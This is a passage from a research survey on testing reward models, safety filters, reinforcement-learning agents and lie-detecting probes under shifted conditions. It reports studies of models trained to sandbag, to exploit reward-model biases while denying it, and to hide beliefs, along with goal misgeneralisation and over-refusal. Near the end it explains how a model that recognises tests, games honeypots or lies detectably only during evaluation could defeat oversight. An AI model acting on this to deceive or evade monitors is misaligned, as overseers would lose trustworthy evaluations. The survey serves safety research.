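Matched pairs can also reveal unintended cues in a benchmark. In RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models, every correct solution to a mathematics problem gave its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one gave it under the heading "# Answer". A scorer could therefore get all of these pairs right from the formatting alone.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats in *reWordBench*, and accuracy could fall from more than 95% to 73%. A scorer that relied only on the format would have dropped to almost zero, so the models also used the content. The swap is one of 28 changes that should not affect which answer is better, including paraphrasing, adding typing errors and putting quotation marks around both answers. The best of the seven conventional reward models on the original benchmark lost first place after 18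 of the 28 changes, so even the benchmark's ranking of these models was unreliable.

To make a reward model more stable, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues penalised it during training for giving different scores to an answer and its paraphrase. On ordinary chat prompts, this reduced the average accuracy drop across all the changes from 15.3 to 7.9 points, and it also helped with changes that were nothing like paraphrases. Accuracy on the unchanged prompts fell from 93.6% to 90.5%, perhaps partly because the model stopped using cues that happened to work on the benchmark.

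Testers can also put a cue in both answers, so that it favors neither. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests for sycophancy by adding a prefix to both answers in 30% of the test pairs. A model that relies on the prefix alone can only guess on those pairs, just as the network that had learned position could only guess with the stars and moons. Ravuru and Srivastava's automatic pipeline for finding cues also works on preference data. In RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench, they found three cues: length, formatting and signs of refusal.

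### Do the scores predict what a trained model does?

A reward model's test score matters mainly as a prediction of how a policy trained with that model will behave. The evidence that it predicts this well is mixed.

Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained on them, using tasks in mathematics, code and safety. The correlation between *RM-Bench* and policy performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07), which is weaker than the strong correlation they describe. The corresponding correlation for RewardBench was 0.21. With only four reward models, neither figure is precise. Reward models with higher hard accuracy on chat prompts did have policies that depended less on style, but this comparison also covered only four models.

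Other studies found that, among good reward models, ordinary benchmark scores are poor predictors of training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and RLHF results among the top models. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), six reward models scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained on them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, all scored between 59.5 and 60.4. Reward models could score well on the benchmark and still give worse results with PPO if they had a different base model from the policy or had trained on different prompts.

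A reward model's bias toward long answers can show up during training even when its benchmark score is good. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of different sizes. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, and the policy's score on a chat benchmark depended heavily on whether the scoring corrected for style. Answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model.

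Two of the attempts to make reward models less dependent on surface cues also improved the resulting answers. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues used their more stable reward model to select the best of 64 answers or to supply training examples. A language model judge preferred the results to those of a standard reward model in up to 59% of cases. Liu, Miao and colleagues found less padding and sycophancy after their edits, with about the same quality. Both comparisons rely on a language model's judgement, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* shows that such judges are also biased.

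Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a correction can achieve its intended effect and still make a policy worse. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a reward model's score minus a penalty of $\lambda$ for every 100 tokens, with four training runs for each value of $\lambda$. The table compares the results with no penalty to those with the largest penalty.

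| | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so checking only length and MMLU would have missed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as a shift in optimization pressure from length to confidence. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a policy penalized for length can drop the hedges first. This resembles the image classifiers that relied more on one shortcut after training had weakened their reliance on another. The confident tone may not have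 caused the wrong answers, though, since shorter answers may also leave less room for reasoning.

A fixed set of test pairs can miss this kind of failure because training leads the policy to produce answers that are not in the set. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing a reward model, a correction and four starting policies for which every score on the fixed pairs is identical. After training, one policy has improved, another has improved but picked up a new bias, a third has exchanged one bias for another without improving, and the last has become worse through overcorrection. The proof uses a simple mathematical setting and shows only that such cases exist, not how often a fixed test misleads in practice.

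Pooling prompts can hide a bias among answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, an existing length correction lowered the average strength of the correlation between length and reward across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled all prompts. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five corrected models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval, and for three of them the link between length and reward was stronger than before the correction. On school mathematics, all five favoured longer answers.

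A shifted test is therefore useful for rejecting a reward model but poor for approving one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers also run best-of-N selection or a short training run with at least two different starting policies, then measure length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting answers. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it.

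### Filters and words that sound dangerous

A filter that relies on a shortcut, such as a word common in harmful text, can block harmless text that contains the word (a *false positive*) and let through harmful text that doesn't (a *false negative*).

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) studied the first kind in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments, using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and the classifier gave harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" high toxicity scores. To measure this effect, they wrote toxic and non-toxic sentence templates and inserted many identity terms into each. Because every term appeared in the same templates, the terms carried no information about the right label, so differences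 in error rates between them had to come from the classifier. Adding harmless text that contained the affected terms to the training data reduced these differences without lowering overall quality.

The problem also appears on CivilComments, a later dataset of online comments with about 269,000 training examples and labels for eight identities. Testers divide the comments into 16 groups, one toxic and one non-toxic for each identity, and report accuracy on the worst group. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the last layer of a classifier on groups balanced using surface patterns that their pipeline had found. Worst-group accuracy was 70.1%, as good as with groups based on human identity labels, but the classifier was still wrong about three in ten comments in that group. It isn't possible to tell from this figure alone whether those were harmless comments that it flagged or toxic ones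 that it missed.

Alarming words can also mislead a filter that screens requests to chatbots. A question about how to kill an enemy in a video game is harmless, but "kill" often appears in requests that a chatbot should refuse. XSTest (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones for contrast. It was designed to test whether chatbots refuse too much, but its prompts can also test a filter. Where a harmless prompt has a harmful counterpart, pair accuracy is a good score, because a filter that reacts only to the shared word gets one of the two wrong.

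The safety part of *RM-Bench* uses XSTest prompts to check whether reward models have this shortcut. The better answer is a helpful one for the 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming, and a refusal for the 284 harmful prompts. A reward model that always preferred refusals would be right on 64% of the prompts. Liu, Yao and colleagues report 95.7% for Skywork's model. Even if all its errors fell on the harmless prompts, it would still be right on about 88% of them, so it can't have been relying mainly on alarming words. It did well here despite doing so badly on hard comparisons in mathematics and code, perhaps because a refusal is much easier to tell from a helpful answer than a right proof is from a wrong one.

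If a test used only harmless prompts, a filter that blocked nothing would get a perfect score. In a hypothetical test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, 90% of the harmful requests but only 10% of the harmless ones contain an alarming word. The table gives the results for four invented filters, in per cent.

| Filter | Accuracy on the whole set | Harmless requests with the word: blocked | Harmful requests without the word: allowed |
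|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks whenever the word appears | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Judges content, 90% right in every group | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Blocks nothing | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Blocks everything | 50 | 100 | 0 |

Accuracy on ordinary test data doesn't distinguish a filter that blocks any request containing a particular word from one that judges content. Testing on harmless requests that contain the word does distinguish them, but a filter that blocks nothing would get a perfect score. The test set also needs harmful requests without the word, and because a filter that blocks everything would get all of those right, both tests are needed to identify the filter that judges content.

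A safety filter with a high false positive rate may be relying on a single word, or its developer may have set a low threshold for blocking. To distinguish the two, the tester keeps the threshold fixed and compares requests with and without the suspected trigger word. A cautious filter blocks many harmless requests of both kinds. A filter that relies on the word blocks harmless requests more often when they contain it and misses harmful ones more often when they don't. The comparison needs only four error rates, which a developer can publish without releasing the harmful requests.

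## Testing learned goals and honesty probes

Researchers also use shifted tests to find out what an agent has learned to pursue, and whether a language model's internal activations reveal that it is lying. An agent that always found its reward in one place may have learned to go to that place whether or not the reward is there. A lie detector may have learned the topic or wording of its training statements. To check, the tester changes something that never varied in training.

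### The moved coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test whether agents can handle new levels. The agent starts at the far left, has to get past obstacles and monsters, and receives a reward only for reaching a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, which makes them hard to memorise. But because the coin is always at the far right, an agent that learns to go right earns the same reward as one that learns to get the coin.

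Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels and tested them on levels where the coin was in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end but generally ignored the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway, so its success rate needs to be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, and a baseline that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. Like a question-only model in VQA, this baseline measures how much success is possible without the evidence the task is about.

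The 3.6-point difference is too large to be sampling error, but it doesn't show that the agent aimed for the coin. The baseline agent runs into monsters and lava that a trained agent has learned to avoid, so it has fewer chances to reach a coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues used a better-matched baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent reached the end without the coin less often than this baseline implied, so it may have responded to the coin a little.

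The network's reward estimates suggest that it responded weakly, at best, to the coin. One part of the network chooses the actions and another, the *critic*, estimates future reward. Over 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it.

The agent might also have learned "go to the wall" rather than "go right", because the coin had always been next to a wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent passed through it and kept going all 114 times it got there. But the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so the two parts of the same network had learned different substitutes for the coin.

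Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer, and larger shares helped more. This is surprising because an agent that ignores the coin would lose less than 1% of the total reward if it hit 55% of the moved coins by accident. But 2% of 100,000 levels is still 2,000 levels on which "go right" often fails.

A small share of counterexamples isn't always enough to teach an agent the true goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can produce an agent with the wrong goal if situations that separate it from the true goal are rare enough. The paper proposes training on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, which will include the separating ones as long as the agent ignores the true goal. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues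 rewarded agents for reaching a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Armstrong and colleagues, who work partly for a company that sells a remedy, raised the success rate to 71.70%. Their agent first explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward. The algorithm then produced two candidate goals, a person picked the right one, and the agent trained further on levels with moved coins. This result isn't directly comparable with the standard agent's 59.13%, because that agent had never seen a moved coin.

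### Competent behaviour towards the wrong goal

This kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. An agent that walked into walls after the coin had moved would have lost its abilities instead.

Langosco and colleagues make the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. In one, the path comes from an agent that pursues some reward $R$. In the other, it comes from a "device" $d$, a fixed rule that maps observations to actions without any goal. Each explanation averages over its candidates, weighted by a prior $\eta$:

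$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average greater than $p_{\text{dev}}$. The researchers tested this definition on a small grid, using paths built to imitate each kind of failure. Paths that led straight to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.0674 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, so for CoinRun the diagnosis is based on the agent's behaviour.

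Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. A model misgeneralises its goal if, in the test setting,

1. it is capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning would make it do the task well;
2. its behaviour doesn't fit the intended goal; and
3. its behaviour does fit some other goal that also fitted its behaviour in training.

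The definition doesn't require the model to want anything or to represent a goal internally.

In one example from Shah, Varma and colleagues, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that used a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, although it received its past rewards as an input and could have used them to notice the mistake. This failure is goal misgeneralisation, unlike a second one in which the researchers turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck.

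They also found a case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. Gopher correctly handled new expressions with one or three unknowns. For an expression with none, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. Every example in the prompt was consistent with always asking at least one question, although the instructions said to answer once all values were known.

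### Learned goals in newer language models

In more recent experiments with language models, researchers often start by training a known goal into the model. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues as the clearest earlier example. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of reward models and to deny doing so, and the model also exploited biases that were not part of its training. This is evidence of a more general goal, because a habit tied to the trained biases would not have extended to others.

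Cooney and colleagues trained thirteen models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to have hidden behaviours. One type deliberately gives wrong answers to mathematics questions in English. Another assumes that the user is a woman (or, in a second version, a man) and denies it when asked. To check that the models had learned more than fixed responses, the researchers gave them tasks unlike the training questions. One task was to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the form of the word for "pleased" depends on the speaker's gender.

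The models based on Qwen 3.5 behaved as if they knew the user's gender in 60% of such tasks, and those based on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including some disguised as word puzzles. Even a model that fully held the belief might not reach 100%, because the belief was relevant to the tasks but not required for them.

These results show that a shifted test can confirm a goal as well as expose one. They don't show how often language models acquire unintended goals in ordinary training, because the researchers had planted the goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if several goals fit the training environment, training may produce an agent that is capable in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Predicting which goal an agent will pursue is an empirical question,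 which *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies with agents that learn to seek objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Some of the agents have a second target after the first.

### What a truth probe can learn instead of truth

When a language model processes a sentence, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input. If $h$ is the list, the probe computes

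$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is high for true statements and low for false ones, or high for lies and low for honest answers. They don't change the language model.

Any property that separates the two groups of training statements can determine $w$. If most of the true statements are about cities and most of the false ones are about companies, the probe may measure topic. If all the statements are short, affirmative and written like an encyclopedia, the probe may measure something that tracks whether a statement is true only in sentences of that kind.

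Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed the problem with negation. Their probes were small neural networks, rather than linear probes, trained on activations from the language model LLaMA 30b. They trained each probe on statements about several topics and tested it on another topic, so a probe that had learned only the topic should have failed. They then tested it on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy in per cent for the model's last layer; guessing scores about 50%.

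| Test topic | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after broader training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |

Across three layers and both topics, five of the six probes with the original training scored below chance on negated statements. The broader training, which added the affirmative versions of the test statements and negated statements about the other topic, helped only slightly.

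A probe that ignored the word "not" completely would have scored about 17% on the negated facts, because it would have been wrong on the negation of every statement it had classified correctly. The actual score of 40.8% is closer to chance, so these probes probably combined several cues. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties a probe could confuse with truth, such as "true and easy to verify online" or "commonly believed". Researchers can't remove all of these properties from the training data, because they need statements they can label with certainty.

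*Contrast-consistent search*, a method from 2022, avoids labels altogether. It trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation, with outputs $p^+$ and $p^-$, by minimising

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. The loss can be zero for a probe that classifies sentences by truth, but also for one that outputs 1 for every affirmative sentence and 0 for every negated one. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA, the last-layer probe was close to the second kind. Its average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%. The method includes a normalisation step that should hide the grammatical form, but it didn't work on these data.

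### Does the information disappear?

Later studies found similar failures in newer models. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that truth probes reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.98 on four datasets in their original wording, but performed consistently worse after superficial rewording, even on questions the model answered correctly. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally didn't transfer from one task to another, though transfer was better between some pairs of tasks than others.

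In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. Probes for five types of factual truth also worked on one another's data. But a probe trained on a special case, "expectation-inverted lying", had an AUC of about 0.28 on the factual data, which is well below chance and means it tended to rank true and false statements the wrong way round, much as BERT did with the misleading sentence pairs in HANS.

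When a probe fails, the probe has relied on a shortcut, but the language model may not have. The model may still distinguish truth from falsehood in a way the probe doesn't detect. A tester can check this by training a second probe on the shifted data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) did this and found that the new probes performed well, so the activations still encoded the information, but in a different way.

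More varied training data can therefore help. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the probe trained on all types of data did well on all of them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes work by Kumar in which a change of style alone reduced probes on 27-billion-parameter models to chance, while training on varied styles restored near-perfect detection. *DRIFT* (2026) gives more reason for optimism, since its detector of factual errors transferred well among four datasets even when trained on only one. The researchers fixed the layer in advance, which rules out tuning on the target data. But the four datasets all consist of factual questions and may have a lot in common, so this shift may be milder than a change from factual errors to deliberate lies.

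### From truth to deception

Detecting lies is harder than probing for truth, because a false statement may be an honest mistake. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model is instructed to deceive and gives a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly.

Detectors often do well on lies like those in their training data. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to separate deceptive from honest arguments, with an accuracy above 90% for the best models. They also found between 20 and nearly 100 directions in the activations that encoded the distinction, depending on the model. You can't tell from a high accuracy which of these directions would still work on a different kind of lie.

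Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on statements that followed instructions to be honest or deceptive. They reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code, which set the alarm threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole responses. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses in the role-playing data. The probe is still useful at that rate, but a small scoring choice changed the result by more than 20 points without any shift in the data.

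*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) collects several kinds of lie, some prompted and some trained into the model. As Cooney and colleagues summarise the results, probes of this kind and an older detector based on follow-up questions both performed close to chance in many settings. Wrong labels may explain some of the failures. For a setting that pressures a model not to reveal harmful knowledge, Cooney and colleagues used another model to recheck the labels on Llama 3.3 70B's replies. The new labels differed for 34% of the replies originally labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. If the original labels were wrong in all these cases, a perfect detector would get a *balanced accuracy* (the mean of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of only 76.5%.

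A further difficulty is that models trained to lie may not actually be lying. A model that has learned to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat the words without believing otherwise. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The researchers therefore tested their own models on new tasks before using them to evaluate lie detectors.

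Their comparison covers prompted lies about trivia questions and trained lies about hidden behaviours. The "Apollo" probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The "did you lie?" probe uses the model's activations as the model answers that question. The third detector classifies the pattern of the model's answer probabilities on 50 unrelated yes/no questions that follow a reply. The table gives medians, and guessing scores 0.50 on both measures.

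| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe had an AUC of 0.75 on trained lies, meaning it ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times out of four, even though its balanced accuracy makes it look useless. Its poor balanced accuracy is therefore partly due to the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary chat responses.

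The trained lies differ from the prompted ones in both subject and origin. To separate these effects, Cooney and colleagues prompted a model that had not been fine-tuned to hold the same hidden belief about the user's gender. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was again only 0.50, so the change in subject was enough to make it fail. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that its failure on the trained models came from the fine-tuning.

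A natural baseline for any probe is a judge that reads only the text. GPT-5.5 Pro, which could read each model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies, better than all three detectors. This comparison favours the judge, because the researchers had removed replies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which writes no separate reasoning, the judge scored 0.53 and the Apollo probe 0.84. So activations can add information when the text contains little evidence of a lie.

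*AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on tool-using agents. A probe for falsified reports had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of deceptive runs at a 2% false alarm rate and 18.9% at a 1% rate. The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts that Gemini had produced. The result therefore shows that deception is recognisable in the transcripts, but it can't show that Gemini represented its own report as false.

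### What a failure or a pass supports

If an agent runs past a moved coin, or a probe's accuracy falls below chance when the sentences contain "not", that is evidence that it relied on the cue that changed. Evaluators still need to check other explanations for a drop, as with the labels in *Liars' Bench*. But difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why an agent navigates competently to the wrong place or a probe scores below chance.

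A pass supports a much narrower conclusion, because it rules out failure only under the shifts that the tester tried. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes passed the test with new topics but failed on negation. An agent that has learned to find coins in random places may be looking for a coin or for anything round and yellow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Moving the yellow line around the maze would not have revealed this preference for colour over shape.

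A detector can also pass every such test and still measure the wrong thing. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Even a perfect truth probe would not be expected to flag them. As with other models, no set of tests covers cues that nobody has thought of.

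### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a CoinRun agent, which cannot tell that someone has moved the coin to test it, a capable language model may detect that a scenario is artificial. The altered setting then becomes another cue that the model can use. A model that followed the rule "behave well when this looks like a test" would pass any shifted test it recognised and fail only in real use.

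*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. Researchers usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, which misses cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't mention it.

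Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $m$ of real situations, recognises a share $q$ of test scenarios, and always behaves well in those. If it treats the rest like real situations, the test will show a misbehaviour rate of

$$(1-q)\,m.$$

With $q = 20.6\%$, the test would still show about four fifths of the real rate. With $q = 95\%$, it would show a twentieth, so a model that misbehaved in 10% of real situations would appear to do so in 0.5%. Recognising a test needn't change a model's behaviour, so evaluation awareness alone doesn't prove that a good result is false. Because it might, a tester has to make the scenarios as realistic as possible and compare the model's behaviour in those it seems to recognise as tests with its behaviour in the rest.

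Cooney and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Read and Bloom of an open-weight model that games "honeypots", which are staged opportunities to misbehave. They point out that a model could similarly game the evaluation of a lie detector by lying in an easily detected way during the evaluation and more subtly afterwards. The detector's measured success rate would then be higher than its success rate in real use. One possible safeguard is to train models to evade the detector and see whether it still works, but Cooney and colleagues didn't do this. They also knew of no study that had directly examined the problem for lie detection.
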